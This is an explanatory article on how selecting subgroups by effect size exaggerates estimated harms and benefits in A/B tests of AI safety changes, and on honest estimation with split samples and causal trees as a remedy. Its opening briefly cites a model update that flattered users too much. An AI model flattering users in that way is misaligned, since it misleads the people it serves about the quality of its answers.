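# Sample splitting for finding who a safety change helps or harms in tests of AI systems

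## Why do groups picked for large effects look more extreme than they are?

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version of a product and compares the outcomes. Large companies run tens of thousands of these tests a year, and Microsoft alone runs 100,000, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Developers of AI systems use them too. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, a post about a model update that flattered users too much, describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users and watching aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

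A provider can test a safety change in the same way. A safety change is any alteration meant to make an AI system safer, such as a new refusal policy, a filter, a new model version or a changed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Evaluators often look beyond the average result, because a change that doesn't move the average may still have helped one group of users and harmed another. They break the results down by language, age, type of use and whatever else the provider records, sort the groups by effect size, and look hardest at the two ends of the list. The groups at the ends tend to look more extreme than they are. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Estimates reported because they are large are, on average, too large.

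### Twenty subgroups and no effect

Suppose a provider has 40,000 chatbot users and randomly assigns 20,000 to its old safety policy and 20,000 to a new one. It records whether each user has at least one harmful conversation during the test. In this example, 10% of users have one under either policy, and the new policy makes no difference to anybody. The evaluators don't know this, and they divide the users into 20 equal subgroups.

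They are after the treatment effect, the difference the change makes to an outcome compared with what would have happened without it. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, define it through potential outcomes. Each user has two of them, Y(0) under the old policy and Y(1) under the new, and the effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Here the outcome is 1 for a user who has a harmful conversation and 0 for a user who does not, so a positive effect means harm. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, since each user gets only one policy. Averages are within reach, though. Chance alone decides who gets which policy, so the users on the old policy show what would have happened, on average, to the users on the new one. The average effect among users who share given characteristics x is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

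τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

The evaluators estimate a subgroup's CATE by taking the share of its users who had a harmful conversation under the new policy and subtracting the share under the old policy. In this example, all 20 CATEs are zero.

The estimates will not be zero. Each subgroup has 1,000 users on each policy, and luck might put 94 harmful cases on one side and 109 on the other, a difference of 1.5 percentage points that means nothing. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For two arms of n users each, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give it as σ√(2/n), where σ² is the variance of the outcome. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 10% has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and so for a subgroup

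standard error = √(2 × 0.09 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points.

For the whole test, with 20,000 users in each arm, the same formula gives 0.3 points, so the provider can measure the average effect quite well but the effect in any one subgroup rather badly.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is 2.6 points for a subgroup. Over repeated samples, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, a rate called coverage. Analysts usually call an estimate "statistically significant" when its interval excludes zero, which here means the estimate is more than 2.6 points from zero.

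Now the evaluators sort the list. The 20 estimates are approximately independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1.34 points. The largest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.87, so the largest estimate averages 1.87 × 1.34 ≈ 2.5 points. By symmetry, the smallest averages about minus 2.5. On a base rate of 10%, a policy that had no effect would appear to increase the share of users with harmful conversations by a quarter in one group and reduce it by a quarter in another, a gap of five points.

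Dividing users into more groups makes the problem worse in two ways. It gives more estimates from which to pick the largest, and it leaves fewer users in each group, which makes each estimate noisier. The figures below are for the same 40,000 users, still with no true effect.

| Subgroups | Users in each | Standard error (points) | Average largest estimate (points) | Chance of at least one "significant" subgroup |
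|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.34 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 50 | 800 | 2.12 | 4.8 | 92% |

Twenty candidate subgroups is a modest number. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) describes a search procedure for clinical trials that cuts each patient characteristic at four points and considers every condition, and every pair of conditions, that the cuts allow. Two characteristics can produce up to 136 candidate subgroups. Many of these overlap, so they are not equivalent to 136 independent draws, but an evaluator with a dozen recorded characteristics will have far more candidates.

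### Invented victims and invented beneficiaries

The last column of the table is calculated from the 95% chance that a subgroup with no true effect stays within the 2.6-point limits. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. In the other 64% of tests, at least one subgroup appears to have a significant effect when it has none. This percentage rises if several auditors each divide the data differently.

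The errors scatter evenly around zero, so a false finding is as likely to be an increase in harmful conversations as a decrease. The evaluators have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significantly "harmed" group and the same chance of finding at least one significantly "protected" group. A critic who searches only for harm is therefore as likely to find a false effect as a provider who searches only for benefit. The false effects are also sizeable. A null subgroup that crosses the upper limit shows an average increase of about 3.1 points, because it had to exceed 2.6 points to count as significant.

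An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the estimate for the group at the top of the list contains the true value, zero, in only about 60% of tests. One-sided statements, of the form "the harm in this group is at least so much", are correct even less often. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) shows more generally that when m subgroups share the largest true effect, a lower bound with nominal coverage of 1 − α has actual coverage of (1 − α)^m. With 20 such groups and nominal coverage of 95%, actual coverage is 36%.

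### Unbiased before selection, biased after

Groups picked for large effects can look more extreme than they are even in a randomised experiment, whose main advantage is that its estimates are unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if it would average out to the true effect over many repetitions of the experiment. Randomisation ensures this for each of the 20 subgroups taken singly. If the evaluators had decided before the test to report on, say, users who write in Portuguese, their estimate for that group would be unbiased, whatever it turned out to be.

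If evaluators pick a group by sorting groups on their estimated effects, the top group's estimate is biased, even though the same estimate would be unbiased if they had chosen that group before seeing the data. If the test were repeated, different groups would come top, each partly because its random error was large and positive. Averaging over the repetitions would not cancel these errors, because sorting excludes most of the negative ones. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because the bias comes from choosing which estimate to report after seeing the results.

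In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical analyst who repeats an experiment many times and reports a result only when the estimate exceeds the true effect by 1.65 standard errors. About 5% of the results pass, and all of them are overestimates. Real analysts can't apply this rule because they don't know the true effect, but reporting only estimates above some threshold c also biases the reported estimates upward. Athey and Imbens show this with two groups, L and R. The difference between their sample averages is an unbiased estimate of the true difference, but it is too large on average among samples in which it exceeds c.

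The bias at the top of a sorted list also has a general explanation. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive it from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, which here implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The largest of several unbiased estimates therefore averages at least as much as the largest true effect, and more if noise can change the order. This holds whatever the candidates are. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, treat the demographic group that benefits most from a treatment and the machine-learning model with the best test score as instances of one problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, gives an example with two models that truly solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks. When both are tested on 500 tasks, the winning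 score averages about 51.5%, which is higher than either model's true rate.

Selection exaggerates real effects too, though the exaggeration is negligible when the effect is large. Suppose the new policy in the chatbot test truly raises the rate of harmful conversations by one point in one subgroup. The test has little power here, power being the probability of a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. The subgroup's estimate will cross the upper limit only about one time in nine, and when it does, it will average about 3.3 points, more than three times the true effect. If the true effect were eight points, the estimate would cross the limit nearly every time and would average about eight points. The exaggeration is worst for effects that are small relative to the standard error, which are common in subgroup analyses.

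When an effect is very small, even the direction of its estimate is unreliable. If the true increase in a subgroup is 0.3 points and the estimate reaches significance, it has the wrong sign about one time in four, and the evaluators then list a slightly harmed group among the beneficiaries. Kohavi and colleagues, drawing on work by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, warn that the probability of a wrong sign approaches one half once power drops below 10%.

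When the true effects differ between groups, the estimate for the top-ranked group can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the worst-hit group has a true increase of 2 points, but another group, with a true increase of 0.5, ranks first with an estimate of 3.5. That estimate overstates the harm to the chosen group by 3 points and the greatest harm to any group by 1.5. Berman and colleagues, who write about choosing among treatments rather than among users, call the first error the selective winner's curse and the second the global winner's curse. They show that the difference between the two errors always equals the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the truly best one. A safety evaluator who reports how much a named group was harmed needs to correct for the first error, while one who only wants to know how bad the worst harm might be needs to correct for the second. A method that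 removes one error does not necessarily remove the other.

### What online experiments show

The winner's curse must occur as a matter of arithmetic, but its size depends on how large real effects are compared with the noise, which has to be measured. Two bodies of evidence from online experiments help show how large it is in practice. Both concern the selection of whole experiments rather than subgroups within one, but the same arithmetic applies because in either case a rule keeps the large estimates from a noisy set.

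Deng and colleagues took 1,026 experiments run by a single product team and randomly split the traffic of each into two halves, A and B. This gave them two independent runs of every experiment, on the same product in the same weeks. Using only half A, they selected the 168 experiments in which a measure of user engagement had a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change had no effect.) If none of the changes had any effect, about 103 experiments would have passed by chance, so a good part of the selected set could well have been noise.

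Half B played no role in the selection, so its estimates remained unbiased and could serve as a check. It tended to show smaller gains where half A showed gains and smaller losses where half A showed losses, so the exaggeration ran in both directions, as it does for victims and beneficiaries. The shrinkage was greater in experiments with samples below twenty million than in larger ones, and it faded for the largest effects.

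The same authors also measured how selection affects confidence intervals, using more than a thousand one-week experiments with samples of at least a million each. They computed intervals from one half of the traffic and checked them against the other. Across all the experiments they held back for testing, ordinary 95% intervals had a coverage of 93.4% for the engagement measure and 94.3% for page-loading time. Among those with a p-value below 0.05, coverage fell to about 81% for both measures. The 81% is a rough figure because these selected sets are small (68 and 75 experiments), but it means the intervals missed about one time in five instead of the expected one in twenty.

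The other evidence comes from replication. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested four well-known design ideas, including rounded buttons and faster pages, for which others had claimed large gains. They ran eight A/B tests, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

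A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of square buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. In three replications with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each, Kohavi and colleagues estimated increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them distinguishable from zero. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns* (Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer, 2026) later added a fourth test with 7.4 million users, which gave minus 0.07% on its main measure. With as few visits as the original study had, a difference needed to be at least about 3.7 percentage points on a base rate of 7.2%, an increase of roughly half, to reach significance. Any smaller true effect would either go undetected or be overestimated. If the true increase had been 2%, Kohavi and colleagues calculate, a significant positive result from a test of that size would have overstated it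 by a factor of about 28 on average.

The replications measure the winner's curse less cleanly than the split experiments do, because they took place on different websites and in different years from the original studies. The replicators accept that some of the ideas may work better under certain conditions, although they think it more likely that the earlier tests were too small. In the split experiments, both halves come from the same users, weeks and product, so selection is the only systematic difference between them.

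How exaggerated the effects look in subgroups of chatbot users depends on the ratio of true effect to noise, which evaluators do not know beforehand for any particular safety change. Deng and colleagues found bias and poor coverage in experiments with a million users or more, while a subgroup in the running example has only 2,000 and therefore a larger standard error. But the changes in those experiments mostly had tiny effects, and a new refusal policy might well change the rate of harmful conversations by more than a rounded corner changes clicks. Evaluators can still estimate the effect in a group from users who had no part in its selection. This method exposed the bias in the first place, and it is the idea behind honest estimation.

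## How does honest estimation remove this bias?

Honest estimation randomly splits the users in a test into two parts, often halves. Evaluators choose the groups using one part, the partition sample, and measure the effect in each group using only the other, the estimation sample. Adaptive estimation, the usual practice, uses the same data for both steps. Athey and Imbens built the honest split into the causal tree, an algorithm that searches users' recorded characteristics for groups with different effects. The split removes the bias whatever the search method, so the 20 ready-made subgroups of the running example are enough to show how it works.

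### The chatbot test in two halves

Suppose the evaluators test a new policy on the same 40,000 users, and it again has no effect on anyone. This time they put a random half of the users into the partition sample and do not look at the outcomes of the other half. Each subgroup in the partition sample has only about 500 users on each policy, so its standard error rises from 1.3 points to 1.9, and the largest estimate averages about 3.5 points instead of 2.5.

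Say that users who write in Portuguese rank first, with 44 harmful cases under the old policy and 62 under the new one, a difference of 3.6 points. The evaluators write down this group as their choice and then open the estimation sample, which contains another 500 or so of these users on each policy, none of whom influenced the choice. Suppose 51 of them have a harmful conversation under the old policy and 48 under the new. The honest estimate is then minus 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from minus 4.3 to 3.1.

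If the provider repeated the test many times, different subgroups would come top, but the estimates from the estimation sample would average zero, the true effect. Their intervals, of about plus or minus 3.7 points, would contain zero in 95% of tests, compared with only about 60% for the adaptive interval for the top subgroup. The chance that the provider announces a significant harm in the top subgroup falls from about 40% to 2.5%.

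Honest estimation does not shrink real effects. If the new policy raised the rate of harmful conversations by eight points in one subgroup, that subgroup would nearly always rank first in the partition sample, and its honest estimate would average eight points, with an interval of about plus or minus 4.3 points. A rule that marked down every large estimate would have shrunk this one too. The evaluators lose some precision because each half has fewer users, which makes small harms easier to miss.

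### Why the second estimate is unbiased

To prove that honest estimation removes this bias, let Π be the partition that the evaluators chose and ℓ one of its groups. (If a tree algorithm makes the partition, the groups are its leaves and the same proof applies.) The true average effect in the group is τ(ℓ). The estimate τ̂(ℓ) is the mean outcome of the group's users on the new policy minus the mean outcome of those on the old one, both from the estimation sample.

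Hold the partition sample fixed. The partition depends on nothing else in the data, so it is fixed too, and ℓ is now only a description, such as "writes in Portuguese". The users in the estimation sample are different people, independent of those in the partition sample, so the choice of partition carries no information about their outcomes. Those who fit the description are an ordinary random draw from everyone who fits it. Chance alone assigned them to the two policies, so their mean outcome on the new policy averages out to E[Y(1) | X ∈ ℓ] and their mean outcome on the old policy to E[Y(0) | X ∈ ℓ]. Therefore

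E[ τ̂(ℓ) | Π ] = E[ Y(1) | X ∈ ℓ ] − E[ Y(0) | X ∈ ℓ ] = τ(ℓ).

The equation holds for every partition the first half could have produced, including those that arose purely by chance. The proof requires the group's users to be an ordinary random draw. Under adaptive estimation they are not, because their own luck helped to rank the group first.

The same reasoning applies to significance tests. Ratkovic (2020), in *Subgroup Analysis*, points out that once the first half of the data, and therefore the hypothesis, is fixed, any false positive must come from chance in the second half. An ordinary test controls that chance at its stated rate, however large the search was. In a reanalysis of a survey experiment about international climate agreements, Ratkovic considers 368 combinations of a treatment with a respondent characteristic, using half the respondents to find promising combinations and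 the other half to test them.

The number of groups that evaluators carry over to the second half does matter, because each test there is another chance of a false positive. Ratkovic recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five groups, the p-value threshold for each would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. Correcting for all 368 candidates would have lowered it to about 0.00014.

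Being unbiased for a leaf is a weaker property than being right about the people in it. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, split a tree's error for one person into two parts:

τ̂(ℓ) − τ(x) = [ τ(ℓ) − τ(x) ] + [ τ̂(ℓ) − τ(ℓ) ].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the gap between the average effect in the leaf and the effect for people with this person's characteristics x. Their example is a leaf of people aged 20 to 40, whose average may be a poor guide to the effect on a 38-year-old. The second bracket is the estimation error, and honest estimation makes its average zero. Honest estimation doesn't reduce the approximation error and may increase it, since the algorithm has fewer users from whom to find good groups. If a policy harms half of a leaf by four points and leaves the other half unaffected, the honest estimate correctly averages two points of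 harm for the leaf, although nobody in it is harmed by that amount.

### What the proof assumes

One of the proof's four assumptions is that users are independent of each other. If the same people have accounts in both halves, or if one employer's staff all use the chatbot in the same way, chance patterns in the partition sample can recur in the estimation sample, which is then no longer an independent check. For the same reason, evaluators have to divide the data by user, not by conversation.

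Another is random assignment. Sample splitting protects against selecting groups on their results, and it can't repair a comparison between users who differed from the start. A simulation by Ratkovic shows this well. The treatment affected nobody, and the analysis used a causal forest, which averages many causal trees. When a coin flip assigned the treatment, the forest's 90% intervals contained the true value of zero 87% to 94% of the time across six subgroups. When the chance of treatment instead depended on characteristics that also affected the outcome, coverage fell to between 55% and 63%, even though the forest still split its samples. (A rival method that didn't split them managed 9% to 13%.)

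If a provider has only usage logs and no experiment, Athey and Imbens's extension of the method can be used. It weights users within each leaf based on their probability of getting the new policy, given their characteristics. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affected both who got the new policy and how they fared.

The proof also assumes no interference, meaning that each user's outcome depends only on that user's own policy. Athey and Imbens warn that this may fail where people are connected in a network, as chatbot users might well be. A user refused under the new policy could ask a friend on the old policy to submit the same request. The friend's harmful conversation then counts against the old policy, and the new one looks more protective than it is.

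Researchers must define groups using characteristics fixed before the treatment begins. Language at sign-up qualifies, but "received at least one refusal during the test" does not, because the policy affects who receives refusals. Suppose that 1,000 users receive a refusal under the old policy and 300 of them have a harmful conversation, a rate of 30%. The new policy refuses the same kinds of users and also 1,000 harmless ones, so 300 of 2,000 refused users have a harmful conversation, a rate of 15%. The new policy appears to halve the rate of harmful conversations among refused users although it changed nobody's outcome, and splitting the sample would reproduce this false result in both halves.

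The list contains no assumption about how effects vary between users, so they may change gradually or abruptly and may depend on two characteristics or two hundred. Athey and Imbens point out that once a separate sample supplies the estimates, the only remaining problem is to measure the effect in each part of a given partition, and standard methods are valid for that.

### Growing and freezing a causal tree

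Evaluators who test 20 predefined subgroups can find harm only in those subgroups. A policy might harm young users who ask medical questions without affecting other young users or other people who ask medical questions. A causal tree searches for such combinations by repeatedly splitting users into smaller groups. The procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the users at random into a partition sample and an estimation sample.
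2. Grow the tree on the partition sample. Start with all its users in one group, try every allowed cut on every characteristic (age below 25 or not, age below 26 or not, and so on), and keep the cut with the best score. Then do the same inside each new group.
3. Prune the tree by cross-validation inside the partition sample, removing cuts that do not hold up in held-out data.
4. Freeze the tree. Nobody may move, add or remove a cut after this.
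5. Sort the users of the estimation sample into the leaves by their characteristics. In each leaf, subtract the mean outcome on the old policy from the mean outcome on the new one, and compute an ordinary confidence interval.

The function in *R/honest.causalTree.R*, part of a package for the R programming language, divides the data this way. It grows and cross-validates the tree on the partition sample (called the training sample in the code) and takes the leaf estimates from the estimation sample.

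Evaluators also have to freeze the random division. If they redraw the two halves until the estimation sample gives a result they like, they have used that sample to choose the division, and the proof no longer applies. Ratkovic therefore recommends registering in advance the characteristics that may define groups, the method, and the random seed (the number that determines how the software shuffles the users).

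One practical difficulty in step 2 is that each leaf needs enough users on each policy for a comparison. In their simulations, Athey and Imbens required at least 25 on each. This requirement matters even with a separate estimation sample. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) prove in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* that honesty does not stop tree algorithms from splitting off leaves with very few users.

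The other difficulty is that the estimated effects can change abruptly as a cut moves. Moving the cut from age 25 to 26 might shift a single user from one side to the other. That user belongs to only one policy, so only that policy's average changes on each side, which shifts the estimated effect. Athey and Imbens found that this can produce spurious cuts, especially on characteristics that strongly affect the outcome itself. Their solution is to order the users on each policy separately, group them in fours, and move the cut by one group from each policy at once. This also leaves fewer cuts to try, so there are fewer chances for one to look good by luck.

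*Chapter 4 HTE I*, an online tutorial, applies the method to a survey experiment that randomly varied whether a question about government spending used the word "welfare" or the phrase "assistance to the poor". After pruning, the tree has eight leaves. In the estimation sample, the effect is 22.9 percentage points higher in the highest leaf than in the lowest, with a standard error of 6.6. Another leaf is six standard errors above the lowest, so the wording clearly mattered more to some respondents than to others. But the tutorial's code ranks the leaves by their estimates in the estimation sample. Picking the highest and lowest is therefore a second selection, and the estimated gap between them will be too large on average. Ranking the leaves by their estimates in the partition sample would avoid this, as would a fresh estimate from the third part of the data, which the tutorial sets aside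 for validation.

The tutorial also warns against assuming that the characteristics a tree cuts on cause the differences in effect. A tree may cut on one characteristic because it is correlated with another that matters. If a chatbot provider's tree separates people who write in Portuguese from the rest, the reason could be their language, the countries they live in, or the work they use the chatbot for. The honest estimate shows how much the policy changed the outcome in that leaf, but not why.

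### The honest splitting criterion

To grow the tree, the algorithm scores each possible cut. A standard regression tree predicts outcomes, so it favours cuts that separate users with high outcomes from those with low ones. In the chatbot test these would probably be cuts on past behaviour, because users who had harmful conversations last month are likely to have them again. Such cuts reveal little about whom the new policy affects. Ratkovic gives the similar example of a campaign to raise turnout. Having voted last time predicts voting far better than a talk with a canvasser does, but the campaign wants to know the effect of the talk.

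Athey and Imbens start instead from the error in the estimated effects. For a user i with true effect τᵢ in leaf ℓ, the squared error is

(τᵢ − τ̂(ℓ))² = τᵢ² − 2τᵢτ̂(ℓ) + τ̂(ℓ)².

The term τᵢ² is the same for every partition, so it can't help to choose between them and drops out. Now average the rest over new users and over possible estimation samples. Because the estimate is honest, it averages τ(ℓ) and is independent of the new user. The middle term becomes −2τ(ℓ)². The last becomes τ(ℓ)² + V(ℓ), where V(ℓ) is the variance of the leaf's estimate, since the average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. The total is V(ℓ) − τ(ℓ)². The best partition therefore has the largest average value of

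τ(ℓ)² − V(ℓ).

The algorithm has to estimate this from the partition sample, before anyone opens the estimation sample. The obvious substitute for τ(ℓ)² is the square of the leaf's estimate in the partition sample, but that square is too large on average by V(ℓ), for the reason just given. Subtracting V(ℓ) once corrects it. Subtracting V(ℓ) again allows for the noise still to come, when evaluators measure the effect afresh. With N users in each sample and a share p of them on the new policy, the honest criterion is

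(1/N) Σᵢ τ̂(ℓᵢ)² − (2/N) Σ_ℓ [ s₁²(ℓ)/p + s₀²(ℓ)/(1 − p) ].

Here ℓᵢ is the leaf of user i, and s₁²(ℓ) and s₀²(ℓ) are the outcome variances among users in leaf ℓ on the new and old policies. All of these quantities come from the partition sample. If the two samples differ in size, the factor 2/N becomes the sum of the reciprocals of their sizes.

The first sum grows as the estimated effects differ more between leaves. Weighted by the number of users in each leaf, these estimates must average to roughly the overall effect, so their average square can grow only if they spread apart. For example, an overall effect of one point has a square of 1, but splitting the users into two leaves of equal size, with effects of zero and two points, gives an average square of 2. The adaptive criterion uses only this sum.

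The second sum is a penalty for noise. A smaller leaf has a noisier estimate, but that estimate applies to fewer users, so each leaf adds about the same amount to the penalty whatever its size, as long as the outcome varies equally in all leaves.

In the partition half of the chatbot test, N is 20,000, p is one half and both variances are 0.09, so each leaf adds (2/20,000) × (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.000036. A cut into two equal leaves whose estimates differ by d raises the first sum by d²/4. The cut improves the honest criterion only if d²/4 exceeds 0.000036, so d must exceed 1.2 points, or about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Any difference would improve the adaptive criterion.

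A cut between two groups with the same true effect clears the hurdle of 1.4 standard errors about 16% of the time. If the policy affects nobody and the algorithm tries to cut off each of the 20 subgroups in turn, at least one cut will clear the hurdle in about 97% of tests. The honest criterion therefore can't remove the winner's curse by itself. The separate estimation sample removes it, whichever criterion chose the groups; Athey and Imbens mention that one could grow the tree adaptively and still estimate honestly. The honest criterion is for finding leaves whose effects differ enough to be worth measuring with the remaining data.

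The penalty for a cut is smaller if the cut separates users with very different outcomes, because the outcome then varies less within each leaf. When outcomes are highly predictable, this reduction can be large enough for the tree to make a cut even if the effect is the same on both sides. With a yes-or-no outcome at a 10% base rate, the reduction is modest. Separating one half of the users with a base rate of 2% from the other half with 18% reduces the penalty the cut adds by about a seventh. Still, a cut in a causal tree doesn't prove that the effects on its two sides differ, and evaluators who want to claim a difference need to test it in the estimation sample.

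### Pruning when nobody's effect is observed

The honest criterion is an approximately unbiased measure of a fixed partition's quality, but the algorithm uses it repeatedly on the same users. Early cuts tend to group users with similar, extreme outcomes, which makes the variance within a leaf look smaller than it would in new data. Athey and Imbens explain that the score increasingly overstates quality as the tree grows, so they grow a large tree and then prune it.

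The standard way to choose how much to prune a tree is cross-validation. An analyst sets aside one portion of the data, called a fold, grows the tree on the rest, and compares its predictions with the actual outcomes in the fold. The analyst repeats this for each fold, then picks the level of pruning with the smallest error. This level is set by a penalty α for every leaf, and a higher penalty produces a smaller tree.

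If a tree predicts that a user has a 12% chance of a harmful conversation, researchers can compare the prediction with whether that user had one. They can't do this when a causal tree predicts that the new policy raises a user's risk by three percentage points. One of the user's two potential outcomes is always missing, so they can't calculate the squared error of the predicted effect for any user.

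Athey and Imbens can compare partitions without knowing individual effects, because a tree makes the same prediction for everyone in a leaf. They need only the average effect in each leaf, and the difference between the two policies in the held-out fold estimates that average without bias.

Honest estimation also changes cross-validation. Adaptive cross-validation checks whether the leaf estimates from the rest of the data match the held-out fold, because the analyst will report those estimates. Under honest estimation, the analyst does not report them, so Athey and Imbens ignore them at this stage and compute the honest criterion from the held-out fold alone. This tests the cuts rather than the leaf estimates.

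Suppose a cut produces two equal leaves with estimates of plus five and minus five points, but more than half of each estimate is luck, so the held-out fold gives plus two and minus two. The adaptive score is twice the product of a leaf's reported and held-out estimates, minus the square of the reported one, which gives 2 × 5 × 2 − 5² = −5. Not cutting scores zero, so the analyst prunes the cut and loses a real difference of about four points. The honest score is 2² = 4 minus a penalty for noise. If the fold is large enough to keep that penalty below 4, the analyst keeps the cut, and the estimation sample later supplies an estimate without the exaggeration.

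Honest cross-validation gives noisy estimates because each fold is small. Athey and Imbens used five folds instead of the usual ten because a leaf with 25 users per policy might have nobody on one of the policies in a tenth of the data.

A simpler route replaces each user's outcome by a transformed outcome whose average is the treatment effect. Cattaneo and colleagues give the formula, which Athey and Imbens's paper misprints:

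Y* = Y × (W − p) / (p(1 − p)),

where W is 1 for users on the new policy and 0 for the rest. With equal arms, a user who has a harmful conversation scores +2 under the new policy and −2 under the old one, and every other user scores zero. The average score in any group estimates the effect there, so ordinary software for regression trees and cross-validation works without modification. The code in *Chapter 4 HTE I* prunes its tree this way. The price is extra noise, since the average score also moves when a leaf happens to contain more users on one policy than on the other. In the chatbot example this is minor and raises the variance of an estimate by about 11%. It can be much more serious when outcomes have a high average and vary little.

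### How well did it work in simulations?

Athey and Imbens tested the method on artificial data, where they knew every true effect. They used three designs with 2, 10 and 20 normally distributed characteristics, and assigned half the units to treatment at random. In the smallest design, one characteristic determined the treatment effect. In the other two, two or four characteristics did, and only where their values were positive. Four more characteristics changed the outcome but not the treatment effect, and the rest affected neither. The partition and estimation samples each had 500 or 1,000 units.

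They then counted how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true effect. Each pair of coverage figures below is for samples of 500 and 1,000. The last two columns compare the squared error of the estimated effects when both methods had 1,000 units in total. The adaptive tree used all 1,000 both to find the leaves and to measure the effects, while the honest tree used 500 for each.

| Characteristics | Coverage, adaptive | Coverage, honest | Squared error, adaptive | Squared error, honest |
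|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85%, 85% | 90%, 90% | 0.079 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 81%, 83% | 90%, 89% | 1.071 | 1.149 |
| 20 | 80%, 81% | 90%, 90% | 2.314 | 3.033 |

Adaptive intervals missed the true value up to twice as often as they should have. Honest intervals had almost exactly their nominal coverage, and adding characteristics did not change this, as the proof implies. Athey and Imbens also tried three other rules for choosing cuts. Coverage for these ranged from 74% to 89% with adaptive estimation, depending on the rule and the design, but stayed between 89% and 92% for all three with honest estimation. This is good evidence that the separate sample, rather than the causal tree's criterion for choosing cuts, protects against undercoverage.

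Honest trees were less accurate when they chose their cuts by how well they fitted the outcomes. Their squared error was 1.5 to 2.1 times that of honest causal trees, because they used cuts on characteristics that changed the outcome but not the effect. The honest causal trees also had more leaves than the adaptive ones, because adaptive cross-validation pruned more heavily to limit exaggerated estimates. In the design with 10 characteristics and 1,000 units per sample, the honest trees averaged 11.2 leaves and the adaptive trees 2.5.

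The adaptive trees still had lower squared error when they could use all the data, by 9%, 7% and 24% in the three designs. The original is easy to misread here because a row label describes the ratio as honest to adaptive. The text defines it as adaptive to honest, and the appendix, the source of the errors above, is consistent with the text. Squared error includes both bias and random scatter. An adaptive tree's estimates are biased, but it uses twice as many units both to find its leaves and to measure their effects, and here the gain in precision outweighed the bias.

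These were small simulations under favourable conditions. The effects were real and large, and the noise in the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 0.1, whereas in the chatbot test the noise is far larger than any likely effect. The coverage figures are also for the trees' intervals in general, not specifically for the leaf with the largest estimate, where adaptive estimation does worst.

Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, concede that giving up half the data "may seem extreme" but defend it on two grounds. The confidence intervals are valid however many characteristics the search used, and once the groups are fixed, researchers can fit a more elaborate model to the second half. A safety evaluator could use such a model to adjust for differences between weeks or countries when measuring harm in a leaf, without changing which leaf is measured.

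## What does the guarantee leave out?

Honest estimation guarantees something about one leaf at a time. If evaluators fix a leaf before they look at the estimation sample, its estimate averages out to the true average effect among the users in it. Findings about a safety change usually go further. Suppose the provider's causal tree has eight leaves, one of which consists of users under 25 who ask medical questions. An audit might make four claims:

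- In this leaf, the new policy raised the share of users with a harmful conversation by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 5.4.
- These users are the group that the policy harmed most.
- The intervals for all eight leaves contain the true effects.
- A 22-year-old who asks about medication will be worse off under the new policy.

Honest estimation supports the estimate for the leaf if the leaf has enough users, but it does not by itself support the ranking, the joint statement about eight intervals or the prediction about a person.

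### Picking the worst of eight honest leaves

In the chatbot test where the policy affects nobody, the tree might divide the 20,000 users in the estimation sample into eight equal leaves. Each leaf would have 1,250 users on each policy, so its estimate would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.09 / 1,250), or 1.2 points. All eight estimates are unbiased, but the largest of eight draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.42. The largest estimate therefore averages 1.42 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7 points, and the smallest averages minus 1.7.

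Picking the leaf with the largest estimate in the estimation sample brings back the winner's curse, even though the tree was grown without using that sample's outcomes. The proof of honest estimation requires the choice of leaf to be independent of those outcomes, and this choice depends on them. The top leaf's 95% interval contains zero in only 82% of tests, and the chance of announcing a significant harm there is 18%, compared with 2.5% for a leaf named in advance.

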